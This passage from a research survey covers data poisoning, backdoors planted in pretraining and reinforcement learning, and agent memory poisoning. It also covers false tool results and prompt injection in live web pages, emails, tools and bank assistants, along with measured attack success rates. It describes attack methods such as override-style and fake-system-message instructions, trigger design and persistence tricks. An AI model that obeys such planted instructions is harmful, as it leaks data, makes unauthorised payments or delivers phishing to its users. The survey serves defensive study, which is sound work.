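A second attack depends on when the attacker edits Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach an article. An attacker who edits the article just before then may get poisoned text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the site soon afterwards. By a cautious estimate, this could have worked for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if nobody had limited or blocked the attacker's edits.

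Both attacks have fairly simple defences. The compiler of a list can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and developers can discard any file that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets began doing this after the researchers contacted them. However, the check also discards files with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched. For Wikipedia, the curators could visit articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

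Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found no sign that anyone had used the first attack.

### Poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning

A fixed dataset can also poison the last stage of training. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, which automatically checks the final answer, the dataset contains only tasks and correct answers, and the model writes the responses itself. Guo and colleagues nevertheless planted their backdoor with 200 tasks that tied the reward to compliance with harmful requests.

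They tested candidate tasks on several stand-in models and kept the ones whose outcomes varied most between attempts, since reinforcement learning needs attempts with different scores. Without this selection, the backdoor's success rate on one benchmark fell from 64.5% to 47.8%. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned tasks, not their share of the dataset.

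About 50 samples in supervised fine-tuning did as much as 200 in reinforcement learning. But the backdoor from reinforcement learning generalized better. On tests of harmful agent tasks and harmful code, which were unlike the training data, it succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for fine-tuning with the same 200 samples. Two defences designed for backdoors cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but left the one from reinforcement learning at 57% and 61%. Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches particular answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens a general tendency the model already had.

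The attack's obvious weakness is its trigger, a long passage of instructions and worked examples that anyone who read the task set could spot.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Clean training often fails to remove a backdoor because the data never contains the trigger, so the model never gets a lower score for responding to it. In the agent experiments, reinforcement learning rewarded correct commands on ordinary tasks, and the poisoned models already handled those tasks normally.

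Later training on clean data can still weaken or remove a backdoor as a side effect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor installed by fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time. After clean preference training, the model's answers were equally harmless with and without the trigger.

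Preference training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' agents, most likely because the preference pairs were about conversation and the backdoor produced a terminal command. The first backdoor produced harmful answers, which safety preferences discourage directly. If this explanation is right, developers would do better with clean training that covers the kind of action they fear, though no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training on the same backdoor.

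Safety training doesn't always remove backdoors. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. A method called P-Trojan chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model's weights in a similar direction to learning ordinary tasks, which makes later training less likely to undo the backdoor.

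Huang and colleagues tested a clean-up in which the developer installs a known backdoor and then trains it away. This removed most hidden backdoors, but all the hidden backdoors they tested came from fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining may be harder to remove, because the model has learned it from many kinds of documents rather than one set of similar traces. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues' post-training was small by commercial standards, with only 200 tasks in the last stage. They also did no midtraining, a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning to concentrate on high-quality text. The effect of midtraining on this kind of poison is unknown.

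## One poisoned page remembered in later tasks

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, but an agent with a memory can pick up bad behaviour without any change to its weights. In April 2026, Zou and colleagues tested this with an attack called eTAMP, short for environment-injected trajectory-based agent memory poisoning. A page the agent reads during one task changes what it does in a later task on another website.

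Earlier attacks on agent memory needed more access than eTAMP, in which the attacker writes a single product description or forum post. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted records that a trigger in a later request would retrieve, which required direct access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA, from 2025, plants records through ordinary queries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports an attack success rate above 70%, though under idealised conditions. Zou and colleagues object that MINJA assumes a memory shared between the attacker and the victim. Zombie Agents used hostile web pages, but according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

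### From the first task to the second

The attack works like the lamp seller's. During task A, the agent reads the planted text and saves a trace of the run to its memory. The text tells the agent to open a certain web address, but only when it is on another specific site, so task A finishes normally. The agent then retrieves the trace during task B, which is on a related subject.

Task B takes place on that other site. The software inserts the old trace before the new task, as if it were an earlier part of the same conversation, so the agent sees both the planted instruction and the site it refers to. If the agent opens the address, the site posts a five-star review or orders a product, depending on which site it is.

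Zou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as choosing a text *x* that maximises

Pr[ g ∈ Traj(π, T_B, E_B, m_A) ],

the probability that the malicious action *g* occurs somewhere in the run of task B. Here π is the agent's policy, T_B is the second task, E_B is the website where it takes place, and m_A is the memory of task A. The attacker must also leave the outcome of task A unchanged.

As in the lamp example, a rule that limits an agent to the website of its current task does not stop the attack, because the user has sent the agent to the second site. Checking only the user's request at the start of task B would not help either, because the attacker's instruction comes from memory. Zou and colleagues argue this from the design of such rules and did not test a real permission system. The website rule would still limit the attacker to actions available on the second site, so it should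 block sending the user's data to an outside server.

### The task pairs and the planted instructions

The experiments used about 280 pairs of tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with visual tasks. The agent went from a copy of Reddit to a classified ads site in 84 pairs, from the copy to a shop in 93, and from the shop to the copy in 103 to 106, depending on the model. To make the pairs realistic, Zou and colleagues first ran all the tasks without an attack and listed the products and posts the agent saw. They then paired each later task with the earlier tasks whose items were closest to it in meaning.

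The planted instruction came in three styles. The first stressed its own importance and told the agent to disregard earlier instructions. The second imitated a message from the agent's own system about an interrupted session. The third told the agent to act only if it was having trouble with the website.

The researchers tested the third style with a working browser and with a deliberately faulty one. During task B, a program called Chaos Monkey dropped 40% of clicks, reversed every scroll and scrambled all typed text. Because the faults made tasks slower, the researchers raised the limit on an agent's steps from 15 to 37. The table shows the share of second tasks in which the agent performed the malicious action.

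| Model | Override | False system message | If in trouble, no faults | If in trouble, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The agent almost never followed the malicious instruction too early, during task A. In the four models that Zou and colleagues checked, it did so in only three runs, one with Qwen3.5-122B and two with Qwen3-VL-32B, out of about 280 for each combination of model and style. They did not check GPT-5.2, which was among the most vulnerable models in task B.

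The kind of action also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With faults, GPT-5-mini posted the fake review in 53.4% of runs that ended on Reddit, but ordered the product in 26.9% of runs on the shop and 13.1% on the classifieds site. Zou and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a review as less serious than a purchase. GPT-5.2, however, posted the review in 9.5% of runs and ordered the product in more than 31% on each site.

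When the researchers asked the two most resistant Qwen models to find the instruction in the stored trace, both extracted the right address at least 98.9% of the time. The models therefore did not simply lose the instruction in a long context. But the test described the wording to look for, so it does not show that they noticed the instruction during their tasks.

### What the faults changed

Zou and colleagues conclude that agents under stress become much more susceptible, and call the effect "frustration exploitation". The jump for GPT-5-mini, from 3.6% to 32.5%, is large, but the experiment does not isolate stress as the cause. The instruction applied only when the agent was in trouble, which the faults made more common. An agent whose willingness to follow the instruction never changed would still have followed it more often once the faults began. Testing either of the other two styles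 with faults would have separated these explanations, but the researchers added faults only to the third.

The agents also had more chances to go wrong. GPT-5-mini took an average of 17.7 steps with faults and 7.7 without, and one malicious action at any step counted as a successful attack. If the risk per step had stayed the same, the extra steps alone would have raised its attack success rate to only about 8%, so something else must explain most of the increase. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same rough calculation gives 14%, almost exactly the observed rate, so its increase may be due entirely to longer runs.

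The attack can have a high success rate without faults. The false system message worked on GPT-5.2 in 22.3% of runs with a working browser, about as often as the third style did with faults.

### What the success rates assume

The rates in the table are for cases where the agent has already stored the planted text and its software retrieves it. For the main experiments, Zou and colleagues inserted the text into traces from clean runs and gave the agent these traces at the start of task B. They matched the tasks by similarity but did not run a retrieval system.

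The researchers checked the first assumption in separate fault-free runs in which agents browsed freely during task A. Depending on the model and the style of instruction, 58.5% to 77.7% of these runs picked up the planted text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of the first style fell from 19.5% to 13.5%. Among runs that picked up the text, success rates were close to those in the table. Some of a real attacker's attempts would also fail because the software would not retrieve the stored trace. But the software may retrieve one trace for many later tasks, and the experiment counted only one, so a real attacker could also have more chances to succeed.

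The agents also usually failed at their work, completing between 0.7% and 17.6% of the second tasks in the runs with poisoned memory. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that usually succeed, and newer models have replaced all six of those tested. Zou and colleagues stress that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Their data support this, since GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B each completed 17.0% of tasks without an attack, yet the false system message worked in 22.3% of GPT-5.2's runs and none of Qwen3.5-122B's.

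The agents stored raw traces. Zou and colleagues left open whether storing summaries or extracted facts instead would filter out planted instructions or create new weaknesses.

### Memory that the agent writes itself

Some agents decide for themselves what to save. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested two of them, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Both ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results apply to the software around the model, not to Anthropic's models.

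The researchers took 30 quiz questions and added a request, worded as if it came from the user, to save a rule in memory. The rule made the agent leak information during a later office task, for example by inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. They combined each question with each of four such rules and presented every combination as plain text, an image and a PDF, for a total of 360 samples. The user asked the agent to answer the question, then gave it the matching office task in a new session.

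| | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rule saved to memory | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| Leak in a later session | 55.5% | 81.7% |

The second row seems to count only sessions that began with the rule already in memory, because Claude Code leaked information more often than it saved the rule. If so, multiplying the two rates gives the rough chance that one document leads to a later leak, which is 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code.

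Both agents saved the rule more than 90% of the time when it came as plain text, but only 48% to 67% of the time when it came in an image or a PDF. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, whereas a file needs a separate reading step that marks its content as coming from outside. If so, the lower figures better indicate how often an agent would save a rule from a page it opens on its own.

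The rule also persisted through some ordinary use. With one DeepSeek model, the researchers put up to five harmless question-and-answer rounds between the poisoning and the office task. They report no consistent decline, but all eight combinations of agent and task had a lower leak rate after five rounds than at the start, and the average fell from 80% to 67%. The drop varied widely. The rate fell from 96.7% to 93.3% for calendar events on Claude Code, and from 36.7% to 10.0% for emails on OpenClaw.

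### Summaries, extracted facts and true experiences

An attack on an agent's memory can work even if the memory system rewrites the attacker's words. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into writing, retrieval and use, and counts the writing as successful if the relevant meaning survives. TechRadar describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a travel page names a certain firm as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact, so the memory contains no instruction that a filter could recognise. A month later, the assistant recommends the firm to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

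In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems that process memories in different ways. Mem0 extracts facts, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations, Letta arranges memory in levels, and Memora links facts to the episodes they came from. The attacker only adds text to one tool result in one session. The agent then works through the remaining tasks in a sequence of 3 to 60 sessions, and in some sequences its memory already holds about 48 earlier conversations. The 155 sequences cover office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging on Slack.

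All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. When Yang and colleagues had a language model revise the planted text to suit each system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. Processing a memory before storing it may therefore weaken an attack, but does not reliably block it.

The benchmark also tracks what happens to the text after the first session. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for cases where the software retrieves the original poisoned entry. Propagation occurs when a later session creates another entry with the same content. For example, an agent may retrieve a false preference, act on it, and store a record of the action that looks like further evidence of the preference.

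Memory can mislead an agent even when every stored experience is true. For *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 pairs of clean and poisoned cases and tested six models. Some poisoned cases contained false records, but others changed only which true experiences the system kept or the order in which it merged them into general lessons. For example, an agent that keeps only experiences in which skipping a confirmation did no harm might conclude that confirmations are unnecessary. They found that changing either the selection or the order could cause bad decisions, although the effect of order depended on how the system updated its memory. The researchers set both themselves, so the results do not show that an outsider could control either one.

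According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving memories more readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Making an agent save less therefore sacrifices some of the benefit of memory.

### Memories that contain images

Web agents that work from screenshots may also store images in memory. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked a memory that links text and images in a graph, which the agent searches using its current screenshot. The attack has three parts. A small visual pattern on a web page makes the search return the attacker's entries. An altered image in those entries contains faint text that pushes the model to put its memory ahead of the user's request. The third part is an entry stating the malicious goal, which the attacker can replace without redesigning the other two.

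Zhang and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, four models and four attack goals: visiting a decoy page, leaking private data, transferring money and deleting a file. All the harmful actions took place on local test pages. The agent retrieved the poisoned memory and carried out the goal in 22.5% to 99.15% of runs, depending on the combination tested. Both extremes came from GPT-5.4 in the same framework, the lowest for leaking data and the highest for visiting the decoy page. In one set-up, removing the entry that matched the visual pattern reduced the success rate from 94% to zero, and removing the altered image reduced it to 75%.

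This attacker has more access than the eTAMP attacker because they insert entries directly into the memory, as in AgentPoison. They also need their visual pattern to appear on a page that the agent later visits. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 80% to 94% of runs, compared with 68% to 87% for their adaptation of AgentPoison to the same memory. The results show what poisoned images can do once an agent has stored them, but not how often a hostile page could get them stored.

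### Evaluations that begin with a poisoned memory

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 104 tasks in which the agent's memory already contains a harmful rule. The user's request sounds harmless but includes a phrase that activates the rule, such as a reference to a standard procedure. An agent that follows the rule might then disable a security tool or reveal a password. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 38.5%.

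The average across models was 42%, compared with 9% for instructions in web pages, emails and other content that the agent read during the task. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that agents trust their memory too readily. That is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. In the memory tasks, the user's words appear to call for the harmful procedure, whereas they don't appear to call for an instruction planted in an email. The memory tasks also begin with the rule already stored, so they don't test whether an attacker could get it stored.

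The same benchmark includes 77 attacks that span several sessions. Early steps plant a memory or a malicious add-on, and later steps use it. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 24.7% to 74.0%. The attacker in these tests gives the agent instructions directly, so the results don't measure what a hostile page can do.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every run, which might have favoured its own results. A separate test that didn't use a model as judge suggests that its lead is real. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on each of three agent platforms, using 60 tasks on tampered memory and settings. An automatic check recorded whether the planted content survived a restart and affected the next conversation. Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 80%, and Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate on two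 of the platforms.

On the third platform, SeClaw, which has extra security features, Opus 4.6 had a rate of 31.7%, about three times its rate on the ordinary OpenClaw. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 76.7% on OpenClaw to 30.0% on SeClaw. A model's rate on one platform is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Learning without a change to the weights

For an agent with memory, the probability of an action depends on the stored text *m* as well as the current observation *o*, so its policy can be written π(o, m). Fine-tuning changes π, while memory poisoning changes only *m*. The user may see the same result either way, because the agent responds to a request differently than it did before the experience. A conditional instruction in memory can work like a backdoor, and in eTAMP the second website was the trigger.

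A poisoned memory is much easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's weights, because people can read and delete it. TechRadar advises users to check the memories in their assistant's settings from time to time. Nobody can read a backdoor this way, and removing one takes further training that may not work.

However, poisoned entries can be hard to find and delete. A user who deletes the original entry may miss copies made in later sessions, and a false preference can look like something the user once said. Reading the entries one by one would not expose a bad selection of true experiences, and the user could easily miss faint text in a stored image.

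Poisoned weights affect everyone who uses the model, but a poisoned memory normally affects one user. The exceptions are memories that several people share, such as the one MINJA assumes. A popular page could also poison many users' separate memories as their agents visit it. Replacing the model with one trained from clean data would remove a backdoor in the weights, but the new model would still read the poisoned memory and might follow the instructions in it.

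## False tool results and hostile pages in deployed agents

An agent with an uncorrupted model and an empty memory can still go wrong because of something it reads during the current task. The lamp seller hid an instruction about which lamp to choose, but could have planted a false fact instead, such as an invented review score or a claim that a rival lamp had a safety recall. An agent that believed the claim would buy the seller's lamp while doing exactly what its user asked, and the page would contain no command for a filter to detect. A model that never obeyed text on a web page could still believe a false price.

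### False facts in search results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how agents handle false facts. They built a program called POTEMKIN that intercepts the result of each tool call, alters it and passes it to the agent in the normal format. It works from saved copies of search results and papers, so every agent sees the same material.

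In one set of tests, the agents had to decide whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true, using ten retrieved passages. One, three or five of the passages were false ones written by a Gemini model. The researchers measured the share of an agent's verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where it declined to decide.

The first five agents tested ran on models from 2024. With no false passages, they gave wrong verdicts on 5% to 15% of claims. One false passage in ten raised the average error rate to 40%, three raised it to 56% and five to 58%. The result for one false passage is more worrying than the result for five, because the agent had nine other passages to compare it with and because it means an attacker doesn't need to dominate the search results. With half the passages false and nowhere else to look, a careful human reader might go wrong too.

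False passages did the most damage when written in the neutral style of a news agency, which led to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a formal academic style and 37% for rumour. Zhan and colleagues think that training has made models less likely to accept text that is obviously trying to persuade. They didn't test this explanation, but the result suggests that false passages would be hard to filter out by tone.

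They also report that agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident, and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. With about 15 true claims per agent, those rates amount to roughly ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording across all the agents, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

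### Fake references that lead in a circle

The other set of tests used fake papers to waste the agent's time. The agent looked up academic papers and followed their references through a network of 9,878 real papers, to which the researchers had added the fake ones. The fake papers cited each other in a loop, so an agent that followed their references came back to where it started. It had only ten tool calls per task, and it lost some of them even if it believed nothing in the fake papers.

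Zhan and colleagues later repeated both tests on five newer models, with 100 scenarios per model. The table shows wrong verdicts when half the passages were false, and the share of runs in which the agent opened a fake paper.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
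| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama-3's low rate of 5.6% reflects incompetence at the task. It opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is low partly for the same reason, since it entered the trap in 51% of the runs in which it followed references. Sonnet 4.6 may therefore look worse than its predecessor only because it completes more of the task.

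The quality of the fake papers mattered more than the length of the loop. The older agents entered traps built from polished fakes in 55% of runs and traps built from obviously suspicious ones in 26%. GPT-4o still entered the obviously suspicious traps more than half the time.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and resisting fake references are separate abilities. The table doesn't support the stronger claim in their abstract, that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rates on both tests. Among the older ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest wrong verdicts and, counting only runs that followed references, the lowest rate of entry.

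For their statistical test, they trained a simple classifier to predict which attacks of one type would succeed, then applied it to the other type. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cues that make a false passage convincing are therefore little help in predicting which fake papers will trap an agent. The test doesn't show whether a model that resists one attack tends to resist the other, and ten models are too few to settle that. A developer would have to test for both in any case, since the model with the fewest wrong verdicts still entered 58% of the traps.

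Wasted steps can also cost the agent's owner a lot of money. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which attackers drew agents into long chains of tool calls, raising the cost of a single query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task, which made the attack hard to notice.

### Instructions found on live websites

The fake documentation page used to get coding agents to pay for a bogus licence key is one of two campaigns in Zscaler's report. The attackers filled the page with keywords so that it would rank high in searches for help installing the library. They put the demand for $3 in off-screen text and repeated it in the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Both versions presented the payment as the routine fix for a missing-licence error. The attack combined a false claim (that a licence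 was missing) with an instruction to pay. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the page could also trick developers.

The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed language models to treat the fake site as the authoritative one and rank it first in searches for DeBank. The site's structured data also listed the real company's address as its publisher. The makers presumably hoped that AI assistants would send people to the fake site to log in.

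Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, using 26 models. For the first site, the agent had a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four models made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama 3. For the second site, the agent had to say which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it saw other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page.

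Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own sandbox, and its report does not identify any outside agent that paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the wallet may have been used in earlier attacks. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't support this.

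*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a wave of fraudulent emails that the company Sublime Security saw in October 2026, with invoices for around $88,000. The senders posed as the chief executive or a founder of the recipient's company, and most of the recipients were financial controllers. A human reader would see ordinary invoice fraud, but the emails also contained an instruction for any AI agent that might be summarising or handling the inbox, written in characters that mail programs don't display.

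*Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes injections on live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the team documented 22 techniques and said its monitoring data confirmed active abuse. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

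Many of the attacks on public web pages are still crude. Google's scan of Common Crawl found several sites with commands meant to delete all the files on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that this simple attempt was unlikely to succeed.

### How common planted instructions are

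Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the instructions, which means that far fewer people devised injections than there are pages carrying them.

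Many of these instructions were not attacks on the agent's user. Some told AI systems to leave the site's content alone, and others were meant to detect bots. But the researchers also found text meant to disrupt AI systems or manipulate someone's reputation, some of it aimed at customer-support agents and software that sorts job applications. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. The page's styling hid many of the rest.

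One page in 100,000 is an average over the whole crawl, but an agent's risk depends on which pages it visits. The makers of the fake library page tried to get it to the top of the searches a coding agent would run. An agent looking for that library would be very likely to find the page, however rare such pages are elsewhere.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to such pages, running 5,200 experiments across 13 models and four page formats, or 100 per combination if divided evenly. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, in smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was lower in formats that kept the page's structure, because the structure showed, for example, that a sentence came from a comment in the code. Korgul and colleagues found no such difference, probably because the buttons and links they planted look like a normal part of the page in any format.

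### Poisoned tools and skills

An attacker can also offer agents a tool. The group behind the fake library page had ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar website with hidden instructions. The repositories were named after tasks someone might want an agent to do, such as monitoring sneaker releases, getting restaurant reservations or automating visa applications. All ten belong to a single account, so we can't estimate from them how many such tools exist.

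*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that an injection in a tool's description can also determine which tool an agent uses. The review cites work from 2025 in which website text or plug-in documentation biased a language model towards the attacker's product over its competitors. An attacker whose tool is chosen also controls the result it returns, and can make that result false.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests with poisoned tool descriptions. In its legal tasks, an agent works with a law firm's files through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. The attack adds a misleading passage to the end of a genuine tool's description. The tool still works as before, so a developer who tested only its output would find no fault. Of 200 legal tasks with hostile text, 67 place it in the firm's documents and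 notes, 67 in tool descriptions and 66 in both. Everything else, including the user's request, matches a harmless version of the same task, so any difference in behaviour must come from the planted text or from chance.

The most useful place for an attacker in these legal tasks was the notes attached to a client's case, because agents treated them as instructions from the firm. Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user installs to give an agent a new ability, pose a more severe version of the same problem. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so it can't protect itself by treating them only as information.

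### Demonstrations on working products

Such attacks can work on products with real customers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent an account holder €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer's description field. When the account holder later asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the software fetched the description, and the assistant delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

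The attacker needed no access to the victim's phone or account, only the ability to send two cents. Bank customers have reason to trust messages in their bank's app, so phishing there is more dangerous than in an ordinary email. Blue41 found the flaw while helping the bank secure its assistant, and it reported a test, not an actual theft.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injection to take data out of the assistant without any action by the user. Over ten days in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

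A recent model can make the same mistake. The security company Reco planted a fake internal note in a customer record in Salesforce's sales software, where an agent running on Claude Fable 5 would read it. The note contained an instruction to look up deals with a different company. The agent had instructions to treat such fields as data and never follow instructions in them, but it ran the search anyway and explained to the user that it was checking for an existing deal. The search exposed nothing to an outsider. But following an injected instruction can look like helpfulness, since a careful sales assistant might have made the same check unprompted.

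### How often current models comply

A single failure like this one doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the best figures on that come from the developers' own tests. The results below are all for indirect injection. Those for Claude are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, those for GPT-5.6 are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the one for GPT-6 Sol is from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

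| Model | Reported | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | OpenAI's tests, average | 3.77% |
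| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | OpenAI's tests, average | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | OpenAI's tests | 2.87% |

These rates are far below those of the older agents in earlier experiments, and they are still falling. Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, had a rate of 5.5% on the benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the table is already slightly out of date.

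The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Gray Swan measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 is an average over attack attempts. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is also a rate per attempt, and each attempt carried that risk independently, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that has resisted one attack on a task tends to resist similar ones. OpenAI's attacks may also be harder to resist, since its GPT-5.6 tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained by rewarding successful attacks.

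The zero for Opus 5 also doesn't rule out a small risk, since an attack that worked 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing in all 129 scenarios. The browser test ran in Anthropic's own software, and another company's product built on the same model may not be as safe.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the manipulative text, and GPT-6 Sol failed on about 0.01%. Injections in web pages, files and tool results are harder to resist because the agent has to use that material to do its job. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

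As TechRepublic points out, these percentages are shares of attacks in a test, not the probability that a company using the model will suffer a breach. The probability of a breach depends on how often the company's agents read hostile text and what they are allowed to do. An agent that reads public web pages all day and can make payments is at much greater risk than one that summarises a firm's own documents, even if both run on the same model.

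These tests also don't measure how agents handle false facts. The five newer models in the POTEMKIN experiments gave wrong verdicts 26% to 52% of the time when half their evidence was false. An agent can't learn to disregard outside facts the way it can learn to disregard outside commands, because it often uses tools to look up facts. The falling success rates of injection attacks are therefore no reason to expect that agents have become equally hard to deceive.

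### Live pages and model training

The live cases described here all concern what an agent did, or might have done, in a single session, and none shows that a hostile page changed a model's weights. Zscaler warns that a fake site could contaminate the document collections that agents retrieve information from, but deleting the documents would undo that. Khodayari and colleagues tested models that read the planted text but were not trained on it.

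Google's examples came from Common Crawl, so some planted instructions have reached the raw data used to build training sets. But developers' filters may have removed them before training. Any that remained may have had no effect, since most are pranks and promotion, and Hu and colleagues needed many consistent documents to plant a command.

To establish a real case of poisoning, someone would have to show that a particular page was in a model's training data and that the model behaves differently because of it. Outsiders can rarely do either, because most leading developers don't publish their training data. A developer could search its own training data for the page, then train one small model with the page and another without it, and compare them.

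## How poisoning an environment differs from poisoning a dataset

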